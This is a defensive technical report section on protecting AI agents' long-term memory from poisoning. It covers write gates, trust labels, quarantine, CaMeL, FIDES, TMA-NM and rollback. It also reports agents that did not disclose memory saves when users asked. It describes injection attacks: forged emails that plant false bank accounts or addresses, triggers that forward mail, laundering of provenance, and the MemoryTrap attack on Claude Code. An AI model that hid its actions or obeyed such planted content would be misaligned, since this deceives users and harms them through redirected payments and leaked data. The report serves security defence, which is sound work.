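Saving a procedure needs stricter controls than saving a fact, because the agent will carry out the procedure's steps. Hermes, as documented in April 2026, did not check procedures before saving them. A safer platform would hold each procedure until the user approves it, and would show the user which tools it calls, which files it changes and which outside addresses it contacts. The software should take this list from the procedure and the record of the task, because a description written by the model might leave out the attacker's step. Any later revision that adds a tool or an address also needs the user's approval.

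### A confirmation the model cannot fake

Several of these controls end with a question to the user. If the agent asks it in the chat, the attacker may have influenced the wording and may also have chosen what the user's answer will authorise. Conditional attacks work this way, using the user's ordinary "yes" as the trigger. The platform also cannot rely on the agent to report a save, because agents did not report some of MemGhost's saves even when the user asked them what they had done.

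The interface can ask the question instead. A confirmation that resists deception would work as follows:

1. The model proposes an entry. The software puts it in a holding area that the agent cannot recall from.
2. The software composes the request for approval from its own records. The request contains the exact text of the entry, any existing entry it would replace, and the source, such as the address of the email's sender.
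3. The interface displays the request outside the conversation, in an area where the model cannot write. It shows the entry as plain text, so that an attacker cannot include a fake button or a reassuring label.
4. The user approves or rejects the entry with a control that reports directly to the memory software. Nothing the user types in the chat counts as approval.
5. The software saves exactly the text it displayed. If the model changes a word, it has to make a new proposal.
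6. If the user doesn't respond, the entry expires. During a background run, proposals wait until the user returns.

The agent must not be able to operate the control itself. An agent that can click buttons in a browser or run commands on the user's computer could approve its own requests to save, so approval might have to happen on another device or require a password.

Even a perfect interface relies on the user's judgement. Showing the sender's address can help, because a user who sees that a preference attributed to them came from a stranger's email has a reason to reject it. The address helps less if the email comes from a colleague's hijacked account.

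Users who receive too many requests will also stop reading them. Suppose an agent proposes 20 entries a day and one in 1,000 is false (both figures are invented). The user would see one false entry every 50 days and would probably be approving requests out of habit. If only the riskiest 5% of entries need approval, the user sees one request a day. If the false entry is in that group, it is one of 50 requests instead of one of 1,000.

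If only some entries require approval, an attacker who knows which ones can aim for the others. An attacker could also cause approval fatigue by sending many emails that each prompt a request. Grouping requests by source would let the user reject the whole group at once. None of the poisoning experiments described here measured how often users approve false entries, so the best threshold for asking is unknown.

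### How an entry gets its trust label

The gate and the confirmation both depend on a record of where each entry came from. The software can record this provenance reliably only if it labels each piece of text on arrival, according to the route it took. Messages typed by the user and the bodies of emails get different labels. Text that a link has put into the message box should get an outside label, even though it will appear in the conversation as the user's message. The software can detect this difference when the link opens the assistant, but the model may not be able to.

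An entry often depends on several pieces of text, and the cautious rule is to give it the lowest label among them. Information-flow control, a long-established approach in computer security, uses the same rule. If L is the trust label and x₁ to xₙ are the items that influenced the entry, then:

L(entry) = min(L(x₁), L(x₂), …, L(xₙ))

In an invented example with trust labels from 0 to 3, the user's request is labelled 3, a verified colleague's message 2 and a stranger's email 1. A summary of all three gets the lowest label, 1, however little of it came from the stranger. Averaging the labels would give 2, which would let an attacker's claim gain trust from the genuine text around it.

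It is hard to tell which items influenced the entry. The model could list its sources, but models track sources poorly, and the attacker's text could also affect which ones it lists. The software therefore has to treat everything that was in the context window when the model wrote the entry as a possible influence.

#### Why provenance cannot be added later

If the software saves an entry without its source, there is often no dependable way to recover the source later. Models rewrite what they save, so an entry such as "the user prefers invoices in PDF" would read the same whether it came from the user or from an email that claimed to describe the user. An investigator could search old conversations for similar text, but might find several matches, or none if the email has since disappeared. The time of the save narrows the search to one session, but that session may have included dozens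 of documents.

Later processing removes more information, because compaction combines many statements into one paragraph and an update may merge a new claim into an old entry. With a separate memory manager, the source can be missing from the start. The manager in the sleeper study never received the document, so it could have recorded only that the claim appeared in the assistant's reply. To preserve the document's label, the software would have had to attach it to the reply before passing the reply to the manager.

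#### When nearly everything becomes untrusted

Cautious labels spread quickly. If 30% of the items an agent reads come from outside (an invented share), the chance that a context window with ten items contains at least one outside item is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

About 97% of entries saved from such windows, including preferences the user stated clearly, would get the lowest label. For an agent that mainly reads email, the figure would be close to 100%.

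Persistent memory makes the problem worse. An agent such as Hermes loads its memory files in every session, so a single low-trust entry in one of them would lower the label of everything the agent saved afterwards. The gate could then no longer use the label to tell those entries apart.

A platform can limit this spread in a few ways. It can read outside content in a separate session, which keeps that content's label out of the main session as long as only restricted results come back. It can save the user's exact words instead of the model's version, because the copy then depends only on what the user typed. It can also raise the label of a single entry after the user approves it through the interface, but it should keep the original source on record in case the user was wrong.

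Exact copies are longer and less tidy than the model's notes, and approvals take up the user's attention. To avoid these drawbacks, a platform has to accept less cautious labels, some of which will make an attacker's text look more trustworthy than it is.

### AM-Sentry, a write gate with a recall check

*When Agents Remember Too Much*, a paper from July 2026, tests a defence that uses the source of an entry in this way. The defence has to stop GhostWriter, an attack on an office assistant that monitors the user's email and calendar. In one scenario, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address and later sends messages meant for the colleague to the attacker.

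*When Agents Remember Too Much* tested 16 scenarios, five times each, on five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) with four models (the small Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Without a defence, the systems saved about 98% of the false entries, because most of them keep nearly everything they receive. The entries changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. The results below are for emails that state a false fact or make a polite request. These were the hardest to recognise. One detector caught 85% of the emails written as commands but only 6% of those with false facts or polite requests.

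The defence, Agentic Memory Sentry or AM-Sentry, combines a write gate with a check at recall. The gate has three levels of strictness. At the first, a model answers yes or no to whether an entry is likely to be useful. At the second, the model gives the entry scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

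The code admits an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for an internal email, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender.

An instruction from an untrusted sender has a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the gate rejects it. The paper's own example of an attack, a colleague's "new address" from the same sender, scores only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model rates the address as essential for future use but completely unreliable, its usefulness is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the gate admits it. A plain fact never scores high enough on vulnerability to be rejected, whoever sent it.

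The strictest level adds a check for harm. A model scores the entry on seven points, and the code rejects it immediately if the harm score is below 0.6, where 1.0 means no potential for harm. The false address should fail this check because it would redirect the user's messages. The code then combines the other six scores, which cover sensitive information, the source, contradictions with existing entries, embedded instructions, whether anyone can verify the claim, and its likely use. Most of the protection has to come from the harm score, because the source counts for only 30% of the combined score and an entry from an untrusted sender can still reach 0.7, well above the pass mark of 0.4.

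A second model then checks for signs that the attacker manipulated the first. According to the paper, the second model receives the scores and information about the source, but not the entry itself. This is a sensible precaution because it keeps the attacker's text from reaching the second model directly.

At the first level, GPT-5.4-mini admitted about 97% of the false entries and DeepSeek-V4-Flash admitted 80%. At the second, GPT-5.4-mini admitted at least 71% and Gemini-2.5-Flash admitted between 70% and 84%, depending on the memory system. At the strictest level, these three models admitted 15% on average, but Llama 3.1 8B admitted 77%, apparently because it could not follow the more demanding format. For comparison, A-MAC, an existing filter that selects entries only for usefulness, admitted 84% on average.

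With the recall check added, the strictest level reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to below 12% on average for the three larger models and to 20% for Llama. The check drops recalled entries that seem irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. It probably contributed little on the three larger models, since the gate alone would have reduced the share to about 9% if 15% of false entries reached the store and 60% of those took effect. For Llama, where 77% reached the store, the same calculation gives about 46%, so the check must have stopped many of the entries the gate missed.

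To measure how the defences affect normal work, the researchers simulated a working week with emails, meetings and changes such as extended deadlines, then asked the agents to recall information and carry out tasks. On A-Mem, the memory system they report in most detail, the strictest level or the recall check lowered the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tool-call accuracy changed little. The loss was greater with Llama, which rejected many legitimate entries. The test rightly included genuine changes, which resemble the attacks more than other entries do, but one simulated week cannot show what an agent would forget over months of real work.

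*When Agents Remember Too Much* did not test AM-Sentry against an attacker who knew how it worked, and the researchers chose its weights by intuition. The paper counts employees and contractors among the possible attackers, but the scoring is lenient on their messages. At the second level, an instruction in an internal email has a vulnerability of 1.0 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2, so a useful-looking instruction from a dishonest colleague would pass.

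## Platform controls on recall, action and recovery

A write gate will let some false entries through, so the platform also has to limit their effect once stored. It can keep them out of sessions where they don't belong and stop the agent from acting on them. When someone discovers a bad entry, the platform needs a way to remove it and anything the agent has derived from it.

### Limiting what an agent can recall

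The simplest limit is a separate store for each user. The hospital agent that Sunil and colleagues attacked had one memory for all staff, so one person could plant an entry that changed the answers a colleague received. With separate stores, that person could poison only their own. Separate stores for each project keep an instruction hidden in one client's documents out of work for another client. Separate stores don't protect the user or project whose agent read the hostile content. They also limit sharing, which Sunil and colleagues consider necessary in a hospital because each clinician's queries help the others.

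*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to share memory with less risk. Each user has to confirm a shared entry before using it. Once enough different accounts have confirmed it for the same tool, the entry is promoted and no longer needs confirmation. If someone rejects the entry, the software flags it and freezes its promotion, and later users who need it vote on whether to keep it. Deleting it at the first rejection would let an attacker remove genuine entries by rejecting them. In a test with up to 90 agents, none of the direct injections were promoted. An attacker with enough accounts could still supply the confirmations, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get accounts.

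Expiry limits how long a false memory entry can cause harm. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted entries in an email assistant's memory with instructions to send the user's messages to the attacker once the user discussed a subject such as tax or health. The entries still worked after 100 harmless sessions. A platform could delete unconfirmed entries after 30 days, for example, but that wouldn't stop an attack that takes effect the next morning. Recalling an entry shouldn't delay its expiry, or the false entries that the agent uses most would last longest.

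Quarantine keeps unconfirmed entries in the store but away from the model that acts. In the design by Jiang and colleagues, a search returns readable text only for trusted entries. For other entries, the main agent receives a handle, a reference that doesn't reveal the text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the unconfirmed entries and finds the relevant ones. Before the software releases an entry's text to the main agent, a person, a model or both review the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and decide whether to confirm it. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, no Trojan Hippo attack succeeded, whether the agent or a lightweight verifier checked the values. Their formal proof guarantees that untrusted text must pass through this step, but not that the decision will be right.

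*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a stricter quarantine, in which the software promotes only structured entries with little authority into the memory that loads automatically. It acknowledges that this may limit what free-form memory can express.

Trust-weighted ranking is less restrictive because every entry stays available. The software multiplies each entry's similarity to the request by its trust score and loads the entries with the highest results. For example, if a false entry has a similarity of 0.9 and a trust score of 0.3, its result is 0.27. A genuine entry with a similarity of 0.7 and a trust score of 0.9 gets 0.63 and ranks higher, but software that loads five entries may load both. If the store has nothing else on the subject, the false entry ranks first despite its low score. In the MemPoison benchmark by Gao and colleagues, weighting recall by source reduced corruption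 only modestly.

### Trust scores that come from the model

Sunil and colleagues tested a defence that uses trust scores when the agent saves an entry and when it recalls one. A guard model scores each proposed entry between 0 and 1, based on whether the agent's code is safe and relevant and whether its answer is correct. Further checks for dangerous code and for phrases that redirect one patient's records to another adjust the score. The software saves the entry only if the final score is high enough. At recall, it lowers the scores of older entries, drops those below a threshold, and ranks the rest by similarity and trust. One of the checks compares the agent's answer with the correct answer in the dataset, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

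The team ran the defence against 101 malicious queries, using the same model as agent and guard in each run.

| Model | Proposed entries | Saved | Scores of saved entries | Scores of rejected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 0 | none saved | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 151 | 82, of which 54 were malicious | all 1.0 | 0.28 to 0.40 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence kept malicious entries out of memory by rejecting every entry, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, about two-thirds of the saved entries were malicious.

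Sunil and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration, because a strict one can block everything and a loose one can admit subtle attacks. That is true of any threshold, but the two runs used different models, and the paper gives no results for different thresholds. Within each run, any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would have led to the same decisions. In the Gemini run, no threshold could have separated the 54 malicious entries from the 28 harmless ones, because the attack had misled the model that scored them and all 82 had the same score.

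Ageing could even help the attacker. Suppose that trust halves every 90 days and the software drops entries below 0.5 (both figures are invented). A false bank account saved five weeks ago with a score of 1.0 now has a score of 2^(−35/90), or about 0.76, so the software can still recall it. The supplier's real account, saved a year ago with the same score, has fallen to about 0.06, so the software drops it. Ageing makes sense for information that goes out of date, such as a travel plan, but old entries are not necessarily suspicious.

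### A trust requirement for each action

A platform can set a different requirement for using an entry in an answer than for acting on it. A low-trust entry may then inform an answer, but it can't authorise a payment, a disclosure of private data or a change of settings. If an action a depends on the items d₁ to dₙ, and L is the trust label, the rule is:

allow a if min(L(d₁), …, L(dₙ)) ≥ r(a), or if the user confirms a

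Here r(a) is the trust level the platform requires for the action. It could be 0 for checking the weather and 3, the highest level, for a payment. The items include the values in the request, such as an account number, and whatever led the agent to choose the action.

Before an agent discloses private data, the software also checks that every recipient has permission to read it, because the agent can send data to the wrong person even when acting on a trusted request.

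The bluntest way to apply the rule is to block every sending tool for the rest of a session once the agent recalls a low-trust entry. This is easy to enforce, but an email assistant could lose its main function after recalling one note from an email. Das and colleagues found a similar conflict between security and usefulness when they tested four defences built into the memory system. Without them, the attack succeeded in up to 85% of attempts on GPT-5-mini and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The defences reduced this to 0–5% in most configurations, and the strictest, which has a security proof, stopped every attack. The loss of usefulness ranged from small to prohibitive, depending on what the user needed the assistant to do.

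### How CaMeL and FIDES separate control from data

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply such rules more precisely. Both keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When a step needs information from an email, a second, quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it as a variable. An instruction in the email therefore can't reach the planning model.

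That separation doesn't protect the values a plan uses. If the plan is to pay the account named in an email, an attacker can redirect the payment by putting a false account number in the email. CaMeL therefore tags each variable with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python because some of the language's features make it hard to analyse a plan in advance and to give strong guarantees about where data can flow.

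*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the agent revise its plan as it works. FIDES gives each piece of data a trust label and a confidentiality label. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, the software hides it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can use the variable in later tool calls without reading its contents.

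Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on text that is hidden from it. If the user asks the agent to schedule any meeting requested in recent emails, the next step depends on whether those emails contain a request. FIDES can have an isolated model read the emails and return only "true" or "false". A policy may allow the agent to act on that answer, because an attacker can do little with a single bit. The isolated model then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

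Costa and colleagues measured the loss in task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Environment | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
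| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. No attacks succeeded with policies on, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged, compared with 152 against the basic agent without policies.

Some of the tasks the agent failed to complete were ones the policies were meant to block. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Other failures came from the model, which sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so a current model could fail even fewer.

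Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, AgentDyn, in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks. The tasks are dynamic, which is hard for a system that writes its plan before it reads any data, so this figure doesn't represent how much CaMeL reduces task completion on simpler work.

Neither system's guarantees cover memory kept between sessions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) states that both protect only the path from prompt to action within one session. *MemLineage* similarly states that FIDES's labels don't carry over when the model turns what it has read into a new memory entry. If the memory store doesn't keep the label, the next session may load the entry as trusted text.

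### Keeping labels attached between sessions

Louck extends this approach to memory with a system called TMA-NM. It records the origin of every entry and uses only that origin to determine what the entry may do. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, the agent's own notes can only inform one, and entries from outside can't authorise anything. A note gets the trust level of its least trusted source, however harmless its wording. A trusted tool's output also becomes untrusted if the agent gave the tool untrusted input.

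If a payment or other consequential action uses a value from an untrusted entry, TMA-NM allows the action only if at least two independent trusted sources support the value or the user approves that particular action.

Louck compared TMA-NM with four alternatives on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a direct attack, the false entry keeps its untrusted origin. In a laundered attack, the origin disappears because the agent rewrites the entry, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted entries appear to confirm one another.

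| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracing what an entry came from | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Labels within one session only | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The legitimate actions in the last column all had support from trusted sources. When a legitimate action had no such support, TMA-NM asked the user to confirm it. In a separate test without the rule on independent sources, the share of completed tasks fell from 96% to 77%.

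These results need some caution because Louck, the sole author, designed the benchmark and built the versions of the rival defences. The single-session row represents CaMeL and FIDES, but that version assumes that memory is clean, so its failure follows from the assumption. TMA-NM's zeros also follow largely from its design, because its rule ignores an entry's wording and an attacker can't change the outcome by rewording the entry. The result depends on correct labels, which the study assumes. The study does show that the rule can work with existing memory software. When TMA-NM ran on top of Mem0, which rewrites entries, none of 96 attack attempts succeeded, compared with half without TMA-NM.

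*MemLineage* also carries a source's label into a summary, but only if it finds that the source strongly influenced the summary. If it finds no such source, it treats the summary as trusted. An attacker who can make the sources appear to have little influence could therefore remove the warning. The paper acknowledges this risk and suggests treating such summaries as untrusted, which would cause more false alarms.

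Louck tested that stricter setting on a version of the defence. The success rate of attacks through the agent's own summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time. The software also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

### A false bank account, from email to payment

The following invented example uses trust labels from 0 to 3, where 3 means the user and 1 means an unverified outsider.

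A company regularly pays a supplier called Northgate Printing. On 3 March, a forged email in Northgate's name gives a new account number ending in 4417. The agent saves the number, and the software attaches the label 1 and a reference to the email. A few days later, a scheduled process adds the number to a summary of all suppliers, and the summary inherits the label.

On 7 April the user asks the agent to pay Northgate's £2,400 invoice. The agent finds the saved account and proposes the payment. The software checks what the payment depends on before anything reaches the bank.

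| Item | Where it came from | Trust label |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to pay | The user's request | 3 |
| The payee's name | The user's request | 3 |
| The amount | The user's request | 3 |
| The account number | The email of 3 March, through memory | 1 |

The lowest label is 1 and a payment requires 3, so the software blocks the payment. The decision to pay keeps its label of 3 because the software hid the account number in a variable, as FIDES does, and the planning model never read the email's text. If the model had read it, the decision's label would also have dropped to 1. The software would still have blocked this payment, but it would also have blocked any other payment the agent proposed in that session.

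The software then looks for trusted sources that support the new number. The company's supplier register lists an account ending in 9082, and the bank can't match 4417 to Northgate's name. A second email confirming the change would not help the attacker, because it would also come from an outsider.

The platform now asks the user in a window that the agent can't write to. The window shows both account numbers, the sender's address and the date of the email. The user calls Northgate on the number printed in the contract, learns that the account hasn't changed, and rejects the new one. If Northgate had changed banks, the user would have seen the same window and made the same call, so an honest supplier would face a short delay.

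Approvals also differ in scope. Under Louck's rule, an approval covers one payment of one amount to one account, and the software then discards it. Under the design by Jiang and colleagues, an approval covers any later use of the same value with the same tool, regardless of the task, date or other payment details. If the user approved 4417 by mistake, the agent could use it again next month, or in a payment to a different supplier, without asking. Single-use approvals are safer for payments, though they interrupt the user more often.

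### Bad advice that triggers no restricted action

The rule does not protect against a false entry that affects only what the agent tells the user. Suppose a website has planted the claim that Brightledger is the most reliable accounting software for small firms. When the user asks which software to buy, the agent recalls the claim and recommends Brightledger. The agent has made no payment and changed no setting, so the software enforcing the rule has no action to check.

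If the user then replies, "Fine, subscribe us to Brightledger", the request gets the label 3 because it comes from the user. The rule allows the purchase, even though the attacker's entry led to it. The same problem arises when false information leads the agent to leave something out, such as a warning that a medicine is unsafe for the user.

Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence tested, including TMA-NM, which blocks only consequential actions. Costa and colleagues likewise did not count attacks that only changed the text of an answer as successful injections. Louck proposes showing the user where the information came from. This could help with Brightledger if the answer names the company's own website as the source and the user reads the note and sees why it matters.

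Quarantine offers more protection here, because the main agent can't repeat a claim it can't read. But a user who asks for software recommendations wants the agent to use outside information. If the platform releases the claim after someone approves its use, the label records only that approval and doesn't establish that the claim is true.

### Keeping a record that supports recovery

Suppose instead that the company's platform had no rule for payments. The agent pays the false account in April and again in May, and Northgate then asks about its missing money. The platform has to trace what happened and clean the memory.

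It needs a log of every change to the store, including what changed, when, and from which source. To make tampering visible, the software can link the records in a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Each record's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If someone edits record 40, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole machine could recalculate them all, so the platform should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint off that machine. TMA-NM keeps its log this way. In Louck's tests, removing the log didn't change the number of successful attacks or completed tasks, because a log provides evidence but doesn't block anything.

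The log should also record deletions. In *MemLineage*, deleting an entry adds a marker that identifies the entry and the reason for its deletion, while the original log record stays. An attacker therefore can't plant an entry, wait for it to work and then erase every sign of it.

Fingerprints can prove that an entry changed, but they can't restore the old text. To do that, the platform has to keep earlier versions of each entry. It can then roll the whole store back to 2 March, the day before the email arrived. But if the agent has saved ten entries a day for the 70 days since then, a full rollback would delete nearly 700 genuine entries along with a handful of bad ones.

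### Removing what came from a bad entry

A selective rollback removes only the bad entry and whatever the agent derived from it. In the Northgate case, four entries contain the false account number:

| Entry | How it arose | What the platform should do |
|---|---|---|
| The account number | Saved from the email | Delete it |
| The summary of suppliers | Combined the number with genuine entries | Rebuild it from the genuine entries |
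| The record of the April payment | Saved as a successful task | Keep it for the investigation, but block recall |
| The procedure for paying Northgate | Written after the April payment | Disable it until the user approves a corrected version |

If the user deletes only the first entry, the agent can still find the number in the other three. The procedure is the most dangerous of these because the agent follows its steps without looking up the account again. It may also be the hardest to repair. Dash and colleagues warn that later steps can come to depend on the harmful one, in which case removing it could break the procedure. Restoring a version from before the attack is then safer, if one exists.

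The software finds derived entries by following the recorded links from each entry to those the agent made from it. Deciding what counts as a link is difficult. *MemLineage* gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly one entry influenced the next, and follows only links above a threshold. In one of its tests, which used preset weights instead of a live model, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later one was 30% weaker, so the fifth had a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 would miss the fifth link, and the software would treat the entry at the end of the chain as clean.

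The cautious alternative is to count every entry in the context window as a source. In an agent that loads its memory files in every session, such as Hermes, a selective rollback would remove nearly as much as a full one. A platform could delete entries with strong links and hold those with weak links for review, since reviewing a genuine note does less harm than leaving a false account number in place.

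### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring the memory doesn't reverse the April and May payments. The company has to ask its bank to recover the money, and may not get it back. Restoring the memory also doesn't undo an email the agent has sent, an attacker's access to private data, or a decision someone made on bad advice. A good log can list every action that used the false entry, so the company knows which payments to dispute and whom to warn.

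Rollback also covers only the platform's own store. If a colleague copied the supplier summary into a spreadsheet, or another company's agent saved it, the links do not extend to that copy. The false number could return when an agent reads the spreadsheet, so the platform should also block that number from entering memory again.

The available tests cover only parts of this process. The recovery test in *MemLineage* corrected a proposed payment but did not repair the memory behind it. The software replaced the attacker's recipient and amount with values from a trusted bill, and refused the payment if it had no such bill. Jiang and colleagues simulated how a community of users removes disputed entries from a shared store, and found that the risk of removing genuine ones falls as the community grows. The defence by Sunil and colleagues also removes old, low-trust entries, but in the GPT-4o-mini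 run the store was empty, so there was nothing to remove.

The most direct evidence is still the removal test by Gao and colleagues, in which removing the poisoned entries usually restored the correct response. However, the researchers knew which entries to remove, and the agent hadn't spent weeks building summaries and procedures on them. A realistic test would let the agent work with a false entry for weeks before attempting a rollback, then count both the requests that still go wrong and the genuine entries that the rollback removed.

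## Who can supply each protection, and what platforms offer today

A selective rollback is possible only if the platform has kept a history of the memory store, because a user can't reconstruct one later. Checking a supplier's account number against a signed contract needs nothing from the platform. A protection needs the platform if it requires any of these:

- access to content before the agent saves it
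- knowledge of where the content came from
- the power to block a write or an action
- a complete history of the memory

Such a protection has to be part of the software that handles the agent's memory or actions, so only someone who controls that software can supply it. With a hosted assistant, that is normally the platform. But if an action also passes through a system outside the agent, that system can provide protection. For example, a bank can hold a payment until the user approves it, and the user can revoke the agent's mailbox access at the email provider.

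| Protection | What it requires | Who can supply it | Two parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a detail against an outside record | None of the four | User | No |
| Reviewing and deleting visible entries | None of the four | User | No |
| Revoking account access or removing tools | Blocking actions | User or deployer | No |
| Temporary chat | Blocking writes | Platform offers it, user opens it | Yes |
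| Scanning documents | Content before saving | Deployer or platform | No |
| Warnings in the system prompt | None of the four | Deployer or platform writes them, model maker trains the model to follow them | Yes |
| Training against embedded instructions | None of the four | Model maker | No |
| Activation probe | Content before saving | Whoever runs the model | No |
| Write gate | Content before saving, source, blocking writes | Platform | No |
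| Compulsory approval of entries | Blocking writes | Platform enforces it, user decides | Yes |
| Source records and trust labels | Source | Platform | No |
| Separate stores | Blocking access across stores | Platform separates them, deployer sets the boundaries | Yes |
| Trust requirement for actions | Source, blocking actions | Platform enforces it, deployer sets the levels | Yes |
| Expiry of unconfirmed entries | Source, blocking recall | Platform | No |
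| Log of changes | Complete history | Platform | No |
| Selective rollback | Source, complete history | Platform repairs the store, user or deployer identifies the false entry | Yes |

When a protection needs two parties, the platform usually provides the mechanism and relies on someone else's judgement. A user may approve a memory entry, but only the platform can make approval compulsory. The platform can require a trusted source before the agent makes a payment, but only the company using the agent knows whether its supplier register is reliable.

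### Hosted and self-hosted agents

Someone who installs OpenClaw or Hermes on their own machine is both user and deployer. Because they can change the code, they also have most of the platform's powers and could add a write gate themselves.

Developers may not get round to adding these protections, however. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida assesses an agent he built to analyse his health data against OWASP's guidelines on memory. Every message the agent saves passes through one piece of code, which would be an ideal place for a check, but he had not yet added one. He had also not set an expiry date for stored conversations or tested the agent with a poisoned history.

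Velida considers trust scores unnecessary for his project because he is the only person who writes and reads its conversations. Leaving them out is reasonable for an agent whose tools return only his own health records, but it would be a mistake for a single-user agent that reads email, because email brings strangers' text into the conversations.

His sample code for trust scores also shows how a home-made control can leave a gap. Each message starts with the full score of 1.0 and needs no human verification for its first 24 hours, so a poisoned message could affect the agent immediately and keep its influence until the next day.

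A company that uses a hosted assistant can filter incoming email, restrict connected accounts and turn memory off, but it often can't put its own check between the assistant and its memory store. If it wants a write gate or source records, it has to ask for them when it buys the product.

Developer services fall between these cases. Amazon's AgentCore Memory, for example, stores memory for agents that companies build themselves. Under the Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*, Amazon is responsible for the infrastructure, while the customer is responsible for validating input and helping to prevent prompt injection in the process that extracts long-term memories.

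Amazon runs that process in the background, after the customer's code has handed over the conversation. The customer therefore has to check content before handing it over, and AWS recommends using Guardrails, Amazon's content filter. It warns against checking only what users type, because tools, other agents and the merging of old entries also add text to memory. Doubtful items should go to a queue for human review, with a record of the agent, session, time and source. A customer can build much of a write gate this way.

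Zep, a company that sells a memory service, divides the work similarly. Its *Memory security best practices* leaves the customer's application to decide what enters memory and whether a proposed action can run. Zep also tells developers not to put recalled text in the system prompt, where Hermes puts it.

In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, protection can depend heavily on the developer. According to its documentation, the Python version runs a tool without consulting the model if the last message in the history is a formatted tool call. If a developer lets an outsider supply that message, the outsider chooses both the tool and its inputs, so a model that better resists manipulation would not help.

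### Protections built into current products

The protections that ChatGPT users can see mostly help after ChatGPT has saved a memory. In January 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers began to see labels showing which past chats an answer had used, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. In May, OpenAI extended the labels to other sources and to every consumer plan, according to UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026).

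A label can lead the user to a false memory, but the user may still have to work out how it got there.

Asking users to confirm each save has become harder as memory has become more automatic. OpenAI says ChatGPT originally wrote saved memories only during a conversation, in response to strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process called "dreaming" has also gathered memories. A platform can easily ask the user about a save during a conversation, but with a background process it has to collect its questions for later or save without asking.

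OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode as an optional setting for "higher-risk users". The mode uses software to disable certain tools, so its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026). *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that by June OpenAI was extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones.

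Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's access to the web and outside services, which should make data thefts like the one Rehberger demonstrated in 2024 harder. Its stated purpose is to keep data from leaving, so it may not prevent ChatGPT from saving a false memory or giving bad advice based on one.

Anthropic has changed how one of its products loads memory. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, the attack that Cisco found on Claude Code. A developer copies a project from a repository, Claude Code detects that some packages are missing, and the developer agrees to install them. The malicious content reaches Claude Code's persistent memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that can affect every interaction. It continues to influence the agent in other projects and after a restart.

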